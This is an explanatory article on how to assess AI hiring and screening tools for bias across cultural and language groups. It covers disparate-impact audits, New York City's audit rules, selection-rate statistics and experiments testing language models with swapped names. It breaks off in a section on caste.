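# Cross-Cultural Bias Impact Assessments for High-Stakes AI

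## What a cross-cultural bias impact assessment is

A cross-cultural bias impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system's scores and errors affect people of different cultural and language backgrounds, conducted before and during the system's use. The idea comes from research on hiring, where many employers now use software to filter or rank applicants, but it applies equally to systems that help decide who gets credit, housing or public benefits. Assessors must establish whether the system treats people from different backgrounds fairly and whether the same score means the same thing for each of them.

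Suppose an employer recruits for the same job in London and Bangalore. Applicants in both cities answer five questions in front of a webcam. Speech-recognition software transcribes each recording, and a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and produce language) rates the transcript from 1 to 5 on how hireable the speaker seems. The Bangalore applicants get lower ratings on average. They may have given weaker answers, or the software may have transcribed their speech less accurately. The model might also give higher ratings to the way Londoners tell a story about themselves, or the London applicants might have happened to be older and had more work to talk about. The employer cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these explanations are correct.

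### Where the proposal comes from

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared how two commercial language models rated transcripts from 100 job seekers from India and 100 living in the UK and Ireland. The models rated the Indian transcripts lower on most measures, even with names and places removed. The paper says that standards bodies and policymakers "can mandate cross-cultural bias impact assessments" for high-stakes AI systems.

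Rao and colleagues add only that organisations might have to audit AI interview platforms for disparate impact across cultural groups and document how the platforms handle variation in language, and that a duty to explain AI decisions could accompany these requirements. They set out no procedure. They cite *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, for the term. That paper offers a reporting form for many kinds of AI systems.

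No law or technical standard appears to use the term "cross-cultural bias impact assessment". The nearest general standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), guidance from two international standards bodies. Its table of contents lists "Geographical area and languages" under the description of where a system will run, but has no heading for culture. Anyone who wants to require a cross-cultural assessment therefore has to define it using older practices.

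### Bias, protected characteristics and proxies

A high-stakes decision determines whether a person gets or keeps something they badly need, such as a job, a loan or their liberty. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives hiring and criminal justice as examples. It warns that automated decisions can spread bias faster and more systematically than people could on their own.

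"Bias" is harder to define. In statistics, it is an error that consistently pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which averages out. Schwartz and colleagues consider this definition too narrow to capture the risks of AI. It is also difficult to apply in hiring, because an assessor needs the right score to show that a given score is systematically wrong, and nobody knows an applicant's true hireability. US courts use two other concepts. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice, such as a test that everybody takes, disproportionately harms a legally protected group.

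Researchers who study culture and language models have been less precise. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from that year, including the one by Rao and colleagues, and concluded that this literature fails to define bias accurately or to identify the people it affects. That conclusion is harsher than Bhandari's own summaries, in which several of the papers define bias concretely and name groups of users. Still, Bhandari seems right that calling a system biased is a value judgement, and that researchers should state the values behind it.

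According to Bhandari, Rao and colleagues define bias as systematic disparities in scoring where models favour Western linguistic norms. This definition assumes a cause, but Rao and colleagues had no human recruiters' ratings to compare with the models' and accept that some of the gap could reflect real differences in performance. It is safer for an assessment to leave the cause open at the start. A workable definition of bias would be a systematic difference in scores or errors between groups that is not explained by differences in the quality being judged. The assessor can then measure the gap, look for job-related reasons for it, and work out who is disadvantaged by whatever remains unexplained. Appealing to "fairness" would not settle the definition. *Fairness, AI & recruitment* (Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga, 2024) surveyed the literature on hiring and found no clear, accepted definition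 of the word; applicants and personnel staff mean different things by it.

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, and the list differs by country. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers sex, religion, race, colour and national origin, but does not name first language, accent or caste. *Tackling Global AI Hiring Bias* (Li and Best, 2025), a review of 265 papers, found that research priorities differ too. Chinese research concentrates on gender, age and disability, while researchers in the US and the EU also study race. An audit template written in one country can therefore easily omit the social division that matters most in another.

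A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership without naming it, such as a postcode or an accent. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data leaves its proxies in place. Proxies for cultural background are especially hard to remove because they often lie in the applicant's way of speaking. An employer can't delete that information, as it could a postcode, without also deleting part of what an interview tool judges.

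### How an assessment differs from an audit

Rao and colleagues call what they would require an impact assessment, but their main example is an audit. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, although they describe different work.

An auditor tests a system against a measure fixed in advance. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a British guide to the terminology, describes a bias audit as a narrowly targeted test of one hypothesis, for instance that the outcomes of a decision show racial bias. The auditor typically works outside the organisation and compares the system's inputs with its outputs, without looking at the code. The method descends from field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names. The narrow target makes the work feasible, but finding no gender bias doesn't show whether the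 system is biased against people with certain accents.

The disparate-impact audit is the form most familiar from employment law. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool passes or recommends, and checks whether any legally defined group's rate is far below the highest rate.

The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) defines an impact assessment as a process for anticipating a system's wider effects on equality, human rights, data protection and other outcomes. It is modelled on the environmental and data-protection assessments that organisations already carry out. The assessor first asks whom the system will affect and how, often by talking to those people. In one of the UK government's examples, an employer about to buy software that writes job descriptions consults potential applicants, who point out that non-inclusive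 wording could put them off jobs they are qualified for. The employer then has a trained member of staff check every description before it goes out.

Not every definition of an impact assessment includes the last step, responding to the findings. Bogucka and colleagues note that a review of 38 existing AI impact assessment methods found them to vary widely in topic and format. They also cite a description of these assessments as structured processes for understanding a system's implications, but an organisation could understand the implications and change nothing. A cross-cultural assessment is worth requiring only if the organisation must also respond by repairing the fault, restricting the use, offering applicants another route, or recording why none of these is necessary.

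Another of the UK government's examples happens to show how a combined test score can hide worse results for one group. A supplier reports that its interview-transcription tool gets 97% of words right for native English speakers. The employer asks for a test on native and non-native speakers together. The tool scores 95%, above the employer's benchmark of 90% for human transcription, and the employer buys it. But if non-native speakers supplied a fifth of the words, and the tool kept its 97% accuracy for native speakers, it got only 87% of the non-native speakers' words right, which is below the human benchmark. If they supplied half the words, the figure would be 93%. An assessor would have to separate the two groups' results, and then ask how a garbled answer could affect an applicant later in the process.

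| | Disparate-impact audit | Cross-cultural bias impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool pass some groups at much lower rates than others? | Whom do the scores and errors affect, and does a score mean the same for everyone? |
| Groups | Those the law defines, such as race and sex | Cultural and language groups among the people the tool will meet, with reasons for the choice |
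| Evidence | Selection outcomes by group | Selection outcomes plus experiments, tests of scores and errors, and consultation |
| Timing | Usually after the tool has gone into use | Before use and again during it |
| Result | A ratio or statistical test, read against a threshold | A written account of effects and a decision on what to do about them |

An assessor can draw on several kinds of evidence. Selection rates show how often people from each group are selected. In a counterfactual test, the assessor scores the same material twice with one cue changed, such as the name on a résumé. Tests of measurement equivalence check whether people with the same underlying ability get the same expected score whatever their group. Error rates for different accents, dialects and translated answers show where the system processes speech or text incorrectly before scoring it. The assessor can also compare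 scores with a criterion, an outside measure such as later job performance, to check whether they predict it in each group. People affected by the system can describe harms that are missing from the data.

### Choosing the cultural groups

All of this evidence, except perhaps the last kind, requires the assessor to sort people into groups, but culture doesn't supply ready-made ones. The assessor can use nationality, language, ethnicity, religion, caste or communication style as a proxy, but each captures only part of culture.

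Nationality is easy to record, but it groups Tamil speakers with Punjabi speakers and misclassifies people who grew up abroad. Language separates some groups that nationality combines, but it misses other differences. The Indian participants recruited by Rao and colleagues all reported professional fluency in English, so sorting people by interview language would have put them in the same group as the Londoners, leaving nothing to compare. Ethnic categories vary by country, and a British applicant of Indian descent may choose the same category as an applicant in Bangalore but speak very differently. Religion and caste mark divisions within India that comparisons between countries conceal, and few employers elsewhere are likely to have data on caste. Communication style is closest to what a language model responds to, but it varies with the occasion, and discrimination law does not treat people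 who share a style as a group.

Researchers mostly represent culture with proxies that are easy to record. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, counted 37 that used geographical region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. In a larger survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% of papers relied mainly on language, 22.2% on geography and only 5% on anything else. Language coverage is also uneven. Among the papers in *CultureMINE* that compared ten languages or fewer, over half included English and about a third included Chinese, while all but nine of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times. An assessor who uses an existing test set will probably inherit these choices.

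*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that researchers who treat national borders as cultural boundaries flatten identities that overlap, change and are open to dispute, and so end up describing a stereotype. Its examples include a test set that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers living elsewhere. *CuBEs* (2026), a study of how people in different countries perceive AI behaviour, groups people by country but acknowledges that this can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. It presents the result as a step towards mapping broad shifts.

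The usual reply is that a crude grouping can still be informative. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues that such stand-ins have some use if people treat them as partial evidence of how a community communicates, not as the culture itself. This seems right for assessments, but it depends on how the groups are used. The anthropologists' objection applies in full when the label determines how the system treats an individual, as when a developer instructs a model to expect formal speech from Indian applicants or an employer adds half a point to every score from Bangalore. When an assessor compares average scores in two countries to see whether a gap exists, nobody's score depends on the label. Without any grouping, the Bangalore applicants would have no way to show that the tool marks them down.

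Even when groups are used only for measurement, their labels can mislead assessors about the cause of a gap. The "India" group in the study by Rao and colleagues consisted of students aged 18 to 23 at one university. The "UK" group consisted of native English speakers from an online recruitment platform, half of them aged 30 or over, and included four Irish and three American nationals. The groups differed in country, age, work experience and first language, so any of these could explain a difference between them. National averages can also hide a gap. They may match even when applicants who learned English late, or went to schools that taught in another language, do much worse than others from the same country. An assessor can guard against both problems by matching the groups on age and experience, grouping the same scores in several ways and letting applicants describe their own background,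 but this makes the groups smaller and the results noisier.

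## Selection rates: what a disparate-impact audit measures and misses

A disparate-impact auditor avoids most of the difficulty of choosing groups because the law specifies the groups. The auditor needs to know only each applicant's legal category and whether the tool passed the applicant.

### The calculation step by step

New York City requires audits of this kind. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which an employer uses software to screen résumés and decide whom to interview. The software selects 412 of 797 White applicants, a selection rate of 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, a rate of 43.6%. No racial or ethnic category has a higher rate than White applicants, so the auditor divides each category's rate by theirs. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84.

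The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines. An impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this software passes. Falling below 0.8 would not have made it unlawful, but could have been enough to start an investigation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, is now close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

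The ratio takes no account of how many people are in each group. In the same example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors therefore often add a test of whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used a standard one, the two-sample z-test:

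z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) ]

Here *a* is the selection rate of the most-selected group, *b* is the rate of the group being checked, *m* and *n* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the rates. The denominator is roughly the gap that chance would produce if the tool treated both groups alike, and it shrinks as the groups grow. If there were no real difference, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty.

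The gap for the Native American women has a *z* of 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap for the Black applicants has a *z* of 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though their ratio is above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues follow EEOC guidance and count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96, so neither gap counts.

Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but can miss disparities that affect many people. If the software had selected Black applicants at the White rate, about 32 more of them would have got an interview. The test also detects only large disparities in small groups. For the 17 Native American women, *z* would reach 1.96 only if the software selected four or fewer, less than half the rate for White men. Cultural and language minorities within an applicant pool will often be this small.

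### New York City's rules

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, called the bias audit a new and, at the time, undefined concept. The department Mayuga headed at the time of the testimony had to write rules on what auditors must calculate.

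The rules take their categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger US companies report the make-up of their workforce. Auditors must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. The seven are Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The categories do not cover language, nationality, religion or caste. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form, and in December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may therefore eventually need its own categories.

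Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, auditors replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median for everyone scored. The department's example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic applicants, 64% score above the median, compared with 42% of Asian and 37.5% of White applicants. That gives Asian applicants an impact ratio of 0.65 and White applicants 0.58. Both are well below four-fifths, but the audit provisions set no pass mark, so under those provisions the employer can publish these figures and keep using the tool.

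The same example shows why the combinations are worth calculating. Seven of the 12 Asian men score above the median but only three of the 12 Asian women do, and the single figure for Asian people doesn't show this difference.

Splitting applicants at the median score makes different scoring scales comparable, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the lower-scoring group will be above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all applicants, it will interview about 12% of the higher-scoring group and 8% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.64. An auditor who knows the employer's actual cut-off should also calculate the ratio at that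 cut-off.

The rules also let auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission, and the published summary must still give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. In the résumé-screening example, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combined groups with a ratio below 0.8. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio, and readers would have to calculate it themselves. Applicants whose race or sex is unknown, 250 people in that example, appear only as a total.

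The rules cover scores, rankings and recommendations but not the output of software that only translates or transcribes, an exclusion that matters particularly for interviews. If an applicant's accent led to a garbled transcript and then a low final score, the audit would include the score, but nobody would have to check the transcript.

### What happened when researchers separated the jobs

In the department's résumé-screening example, the vendor collects data from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of it. Bommasani and colleagues show how much this pooling can hide. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

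Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. The software did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants. This design favours applicants who play like existing staff, which is one way a racial gap could arise, though the study did not test it.

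Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published a pooled analysis that also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They applied the four-fifths rule and the z-test to positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the analysis of Black applicants. Of these, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions, probably partly because a gap is easier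 to distinguish from chance when a position has many applicants.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are conservative in one respect. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits their expected share to 5%. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Someone investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test. The researchers estimate that about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward if those applicants had been recommended for the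 affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the discrepancy using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse, and 35 Black and 60 White applicants for finance. The pooled rates are 52.5% and 60%, a ratio of 0.88, but the ratio for finance alone is 0.58. Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. If one group applies mostly for jobs where the tool rejects nearly everyone, its pooled rate will be low even if the tool treats everyone alike within each job.

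Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. This seems clearly right, because US guidelines define adverse impact job by job, and applicants compete with others for the same job, not with everyone a vendor has screened. Even grouping the pymetrics positions into broad occupations hid nearly all the adverse impact. But measuring positions separately leaves smaller samples, which make the test less sensitive. Over half of the 1,746 positions did not qualify for the analysis of Black applicants.

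The researchers showed that the software recommended some groups at much lower rates for particular jobs, and that the vendor's pooled figures did not show these differences. In their summary, they go further and say the tools "increase racial bias". That claim implies a comparison with how employers would have chosen without the tools, which the researchers did not have for these positions.

Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think they have therefore underestimated the total adverse impact, since some affected applicants were not counted and many positions had too few people with a recorded race to test. Their reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected. The percentages are less certain, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't, and the gaps among applicants who didn't report it could be larger or smaller.

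The racial categories are a bigger problem for a cross-cultural assessment. Among applicants whose country is known, only about a third were in the United States and about one in seven were in India. London was the most common city. Yet pymetrics asked all of these applicants to describe themselves using US racial categories, which may not fit how people in other countries see themselves, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge.

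### How a category can hide a group

Suppose the employer recruiting in London and Bangalore asks for an audit using these categories. The tool passes 58% of white applicants, the reference group, and 250 of the 500 Asian applicants, or 50%. The impact ratio is 0.86, so the audit raises no concern.

But 300 of the Asian applicants grew up in London and 200 in Bangalore. The tool passes 180 of the Londoners (60%) and only 70 of the Bangalore applicants (35%).

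| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Ratio to the reference group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | – | – | 58% | 1.00 |
| Asian, combined | 500 | 250 | 50% | 0.86 |
| Asian, from London | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Asian, from Bangalore | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.60 |

Asian applicants from London are selected at a slightly higher rate than the reference group, which raises the combined Asian average enough to hide a ratio of 0.60 elsewhere in the category. A z-test on the combined category might suggest that the gap is not due to chance, but it would lead the auditor to suspect race, even though Asian applicants from London have no disadvantage.

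An audit that compares whole categories can miss a large disparity within one of them, because a category's selection rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by their size. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of the category and has an impact ratio of *q*, and everyone else in the category passes at the reference rate, the category's impact ratio is 1 − *w*(1 − *q*). The category meets the four-fifths rule as long as *w*(1 − *q*) is no more than 0.2. It can therefore meet the rule when the tool passes two-fifths of its members at half the reference rate, or when the tool rejects every member of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of it.

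An auditor can find such a group only with data that separates it from the rest. In this case the employer has each applicant's location and could repeat the calculation by city in minutes. But employers often lack the relevant data. Few record when an applicant learned English, for instance. And an employer that kept dividing its applicants would soon be comparing groups of only 17.

### The case for selection rates, and their limits

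Selection rates are still the natural place for an assessor to begin. The employer needs only each applicant's position, group and result to calculate them. The same arithmetic works for a game, a résumé filter or a video interview, so a regulator can compare tools and follow one tool over several years.

The greatest advantage of selection rates is that they come from decisions about real applicants, so an auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which feature of an application might act as a proxy. The pymetrics games did not explicitly contain names, accents or other demographic information, and the company tried to remove group disparities from each model while building it. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the training process included this constraint. Someone reviewing the design might well have approved it, because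 the gaps were visible only in the results for each job.

The same simplicity means an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell what caused it. Either weaker answers or faulty transcription could produce the 35% for the Bangalore applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether those the software rejected would have done the job well. They also could not tell whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. An employer with only a ratio does not know whether to repair its transcription software, rewrite its questions or leave the tool alone.

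Equal selection rates also do not show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what the employer thinks it measures. A lottery would pass almost any disparate-impact audit because it selects every group at about the same rate, but it would be useless for choosing staff. Equal rates can also hide unfair scoring. If the Bangalore applicants were stronger on average than the London applicants and the tool passed 50% of each group, it would be underrating the Bangalore applicants even though the impact ratio was a perfect 1.0.

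Impact ratios also describe groups, so they reveal little about what happens to one person who applies for many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found that among people who applied to four positions using pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. At every number of applications, such total rejection was more common than it would have been if the decisions were independent. The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52, but some people kept applying for jobs where related models turned them down. An employer auditing its own tool cannot detect this, because the rejections are spread across other companies.

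The calculation includes only people who applied. New York's rules define a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary information in the format the employer requires. The data therefore exclude anyone who closes the page after reading that the interview is a recorded video in English, and anyone who gives up after the second question.

These losses can make a tool look fairer. Suppose 100 people from one group begin an application, and the tool would pass 40 of them, compared with 58% of the reference group, a ratio of 0.69. If 20 of those it would have rejected drop out, the tool passes 40 of the remaining 80, and the ratio rises to 0.86. The tool now meets the four-fifths rule, although it passes no more people from the group than before. An employer can check for this by recording how many people in each group start and finish an application. To learn about those who never started,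 it would have to ask people outside its own applicant records.

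## Experiments on AI scoring of interviews and résumés

An employer that sees a low selection rate among its Bangalore applicants still has to find out why. Experiments can help, because researchers control a model's input and compare the scores. Most experiments use one of two designs.

In a population comparison, researchers collect answers from real people in two groups and have the same model score them all. The answers are realistic, but the groups may differ in age, experience, ability or other ways, any of which could produce a gap in scores. In a counterfactual test, researchers change only one cue, such as the name, so that cue must have caused any consistent difference in scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls this design the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. However, a test that changes only names can't measure the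 effect of other cues.

Rao and colleagues used both designs on the same set of Indian interviews.

### The gap between Indian and UK transcripts

Each participant answered five questions for an unspecified professional job. One was an introduction, and the other four were drawn at random from a pool on subjects such as leadership, skills and career goals. The researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Some recordings had technical faults, which left 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts to analyse.

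OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each scored every transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Both models were prompted to act as a recruiter and not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. On the measures where the groups clearly differed, median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK ones.

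Rao and colleagues tested the difference with the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect pairs every Indian transcript with every UK transcript, making 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs, and counts how often the Indian one scores higher. If the two groups' scores were alike, the Indian transcript would score higher in about half of the pairs. The first two columns of figures below are the published test statistics divided by 9,405, with ties counted as half.

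| Measure | Pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, GPT-4o | The same, Gemini 1.5 Flash | UK advantage after allowing for wording (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% | 0.83 |

Every gap was statistically significant except Gemini's on self-promotion.

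The last column comes from a regression, an equation that predicts a score from several factors at once. Rao and colleagues included the speaker's group, vocabulary variety, average sentence length, a readability score, and the frequency of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". UK transcripts still scored higher when these language features were equal.

The researchers also conclude that the models penalised long sentences, which they think could disadvantage speakers of formal Indian academic English. Their equation doesn't support this. The readability score they used, Flesch Reading Ease, already depends on sentence length:

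readability = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Adding one word to the average sentence directly lowers the predicted hireability score by 0.014. It also lowers readability by 1.015, which raises the predicted score by about 0.016. These effects almost cancel, as they do for the other three measures, so sentence length makes hardly any difference. The models apparently gave higher scores to text with longer words. An extra tenth of a syllable per word goes with a hireability score about 0.14 points higher.

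### Competing explanations for the gap

UK participants scored 0.44 points higher on hireability after the researchers adjusted for five features of wording. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between the groups, such as the UK participants' greater average age. Age could matter most for storytelling, where the UK advantage was largest. Rao and colleagues define storytelling as describing a past situation, what the speaker did and how it turned out, and older people have more such situations to choose from.

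Age may not explain the whole difference between the groups, since 50 of the UK participants were under 30 and 64 were students. Comparing only the younger participants would have helped settle this, but Rao and colleagues leave closer matching to future studies. The groups also had different first languages, so a penalty for learning English as a second language would look the same as a penalty for being Indian.

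Whisper might also have transcribed the Indian speakers less accurately. The researchers reviewed 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors were in names, which they had replaced anyway. They accept that subtler errors could have affected the results.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the study had no measure of how good the answers were, neither recruiters' ratings nor later job performance. Rao and colleagues argue that the difference in scores is still concerning because both groups were randomly selected job seekers. But they recruited one group at their own university and the other online, so neither was a random sample of job seekers in its country. The comparison shows that two models gave these Indian students lower scores than these UK adults, but not how the models would have scored equally good answers.

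### The same transcripts with different names

The name experiment avoids these problems because it compares only versions of the same transcript. Rao and colleagues took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. They drew the names from a list of 60. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions.

Neither caste nor region had a statistically significant effect on any of the four measures. Gender had small effects on hireability (p = 0.031) and positive impression (p = 0.034), but follow-up comparisons did not confirm them. The researchers tested three cues on four measures, and one or two such results in twelve tests can easily arise by chance.

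Together, the two experiments suggest that an interview tool could pass a name-swap test and still give lower scores to people who express themselves differently. This would be an important weakness in a common kind of audit. But the name experiment used only Indian names, so it did not test the difference found in the comparison between countries. It can't show whether GPT-4o would have given an Indian transcript a higher score with a British name on it.

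The p-values also don't show how large an effect the experiment might have missed. A name is a few words in a transcript of five answers. If the researchers reused their earlier prompt, they also told the model not to speculate about identity, and an employer whose prompt lacks that instruction might get a different result.

### Name tests on other models

Other studies of names on résumés have used far larger samples and more recent models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model was given 24,024 pairs, matched to real US job postings, and answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone screen.

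GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B), although the two smallest of these gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

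Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after the initial stage. This is plausible, but their evidence of a pro-White starting point comes from a single model, and they did not compare training methods. The effects are also small by the standards of a disparate-impact audit. A gap of 2.1 percentage points would bring the impact ratio below 0.8 only if the model advanced fewer than about 11% of White applicants.

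Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a similar test on five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients, whose names came from a set of 40. They rated them individually, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction. Applicants with Black names were rated about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, but this difference was not significant.

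This null result is more informative than most because Vohra and Ravikiran also measured what their test could detect. They planted disparities of known size in the emergency-care rankings. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. With extra hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place. They could not rule out penalties that small in lending or emergency care.

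The researchers also found unmatched groups in their own data. In one part of the experiment, Black names appeared to get ratings 0.32 points lower than White names, but the two sets of names were attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A similar mismatch could produce most of a gap like the one between the Indian and UK transcripts.

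*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison between British and Indian names. It tested the same résumés for jobs in India with first names associated with five groups, including White and South Asian people. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant differences between groups, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences. In one of them, its median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 85 out of 100 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's names. Results for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both are in use at the same time.

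These results contrast with an often-cited study of résumé screening by Wilson and Caliskan (2024). *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Those models were retrieval systems, which rank documents by how closely they match a query, whereas a chatbot reads a résumé and gives an opinion. The 85% figure measures how often a gap favoured White names, not how large the gap was.

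Even a small bias in AI scores could matter if people defer to them. Guey and colleagues describe a later experiment by Wilson and others in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. A recruiter who makes the final decision may therefore not correct a biased score.

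### Caste: stereotypes, scores and advice

Findings on caste bias differ with the task researchers give the models. *Indian-BhED* (2023) is a dataset for testing whether models reproduce Indian stereotypes. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of its results, popular models often reproduced stereotypes about caste and religion, more than those about race or gender. But GPT-4o did not score transcripts differently when Rao and colleagues changed the caste that a name suggested.

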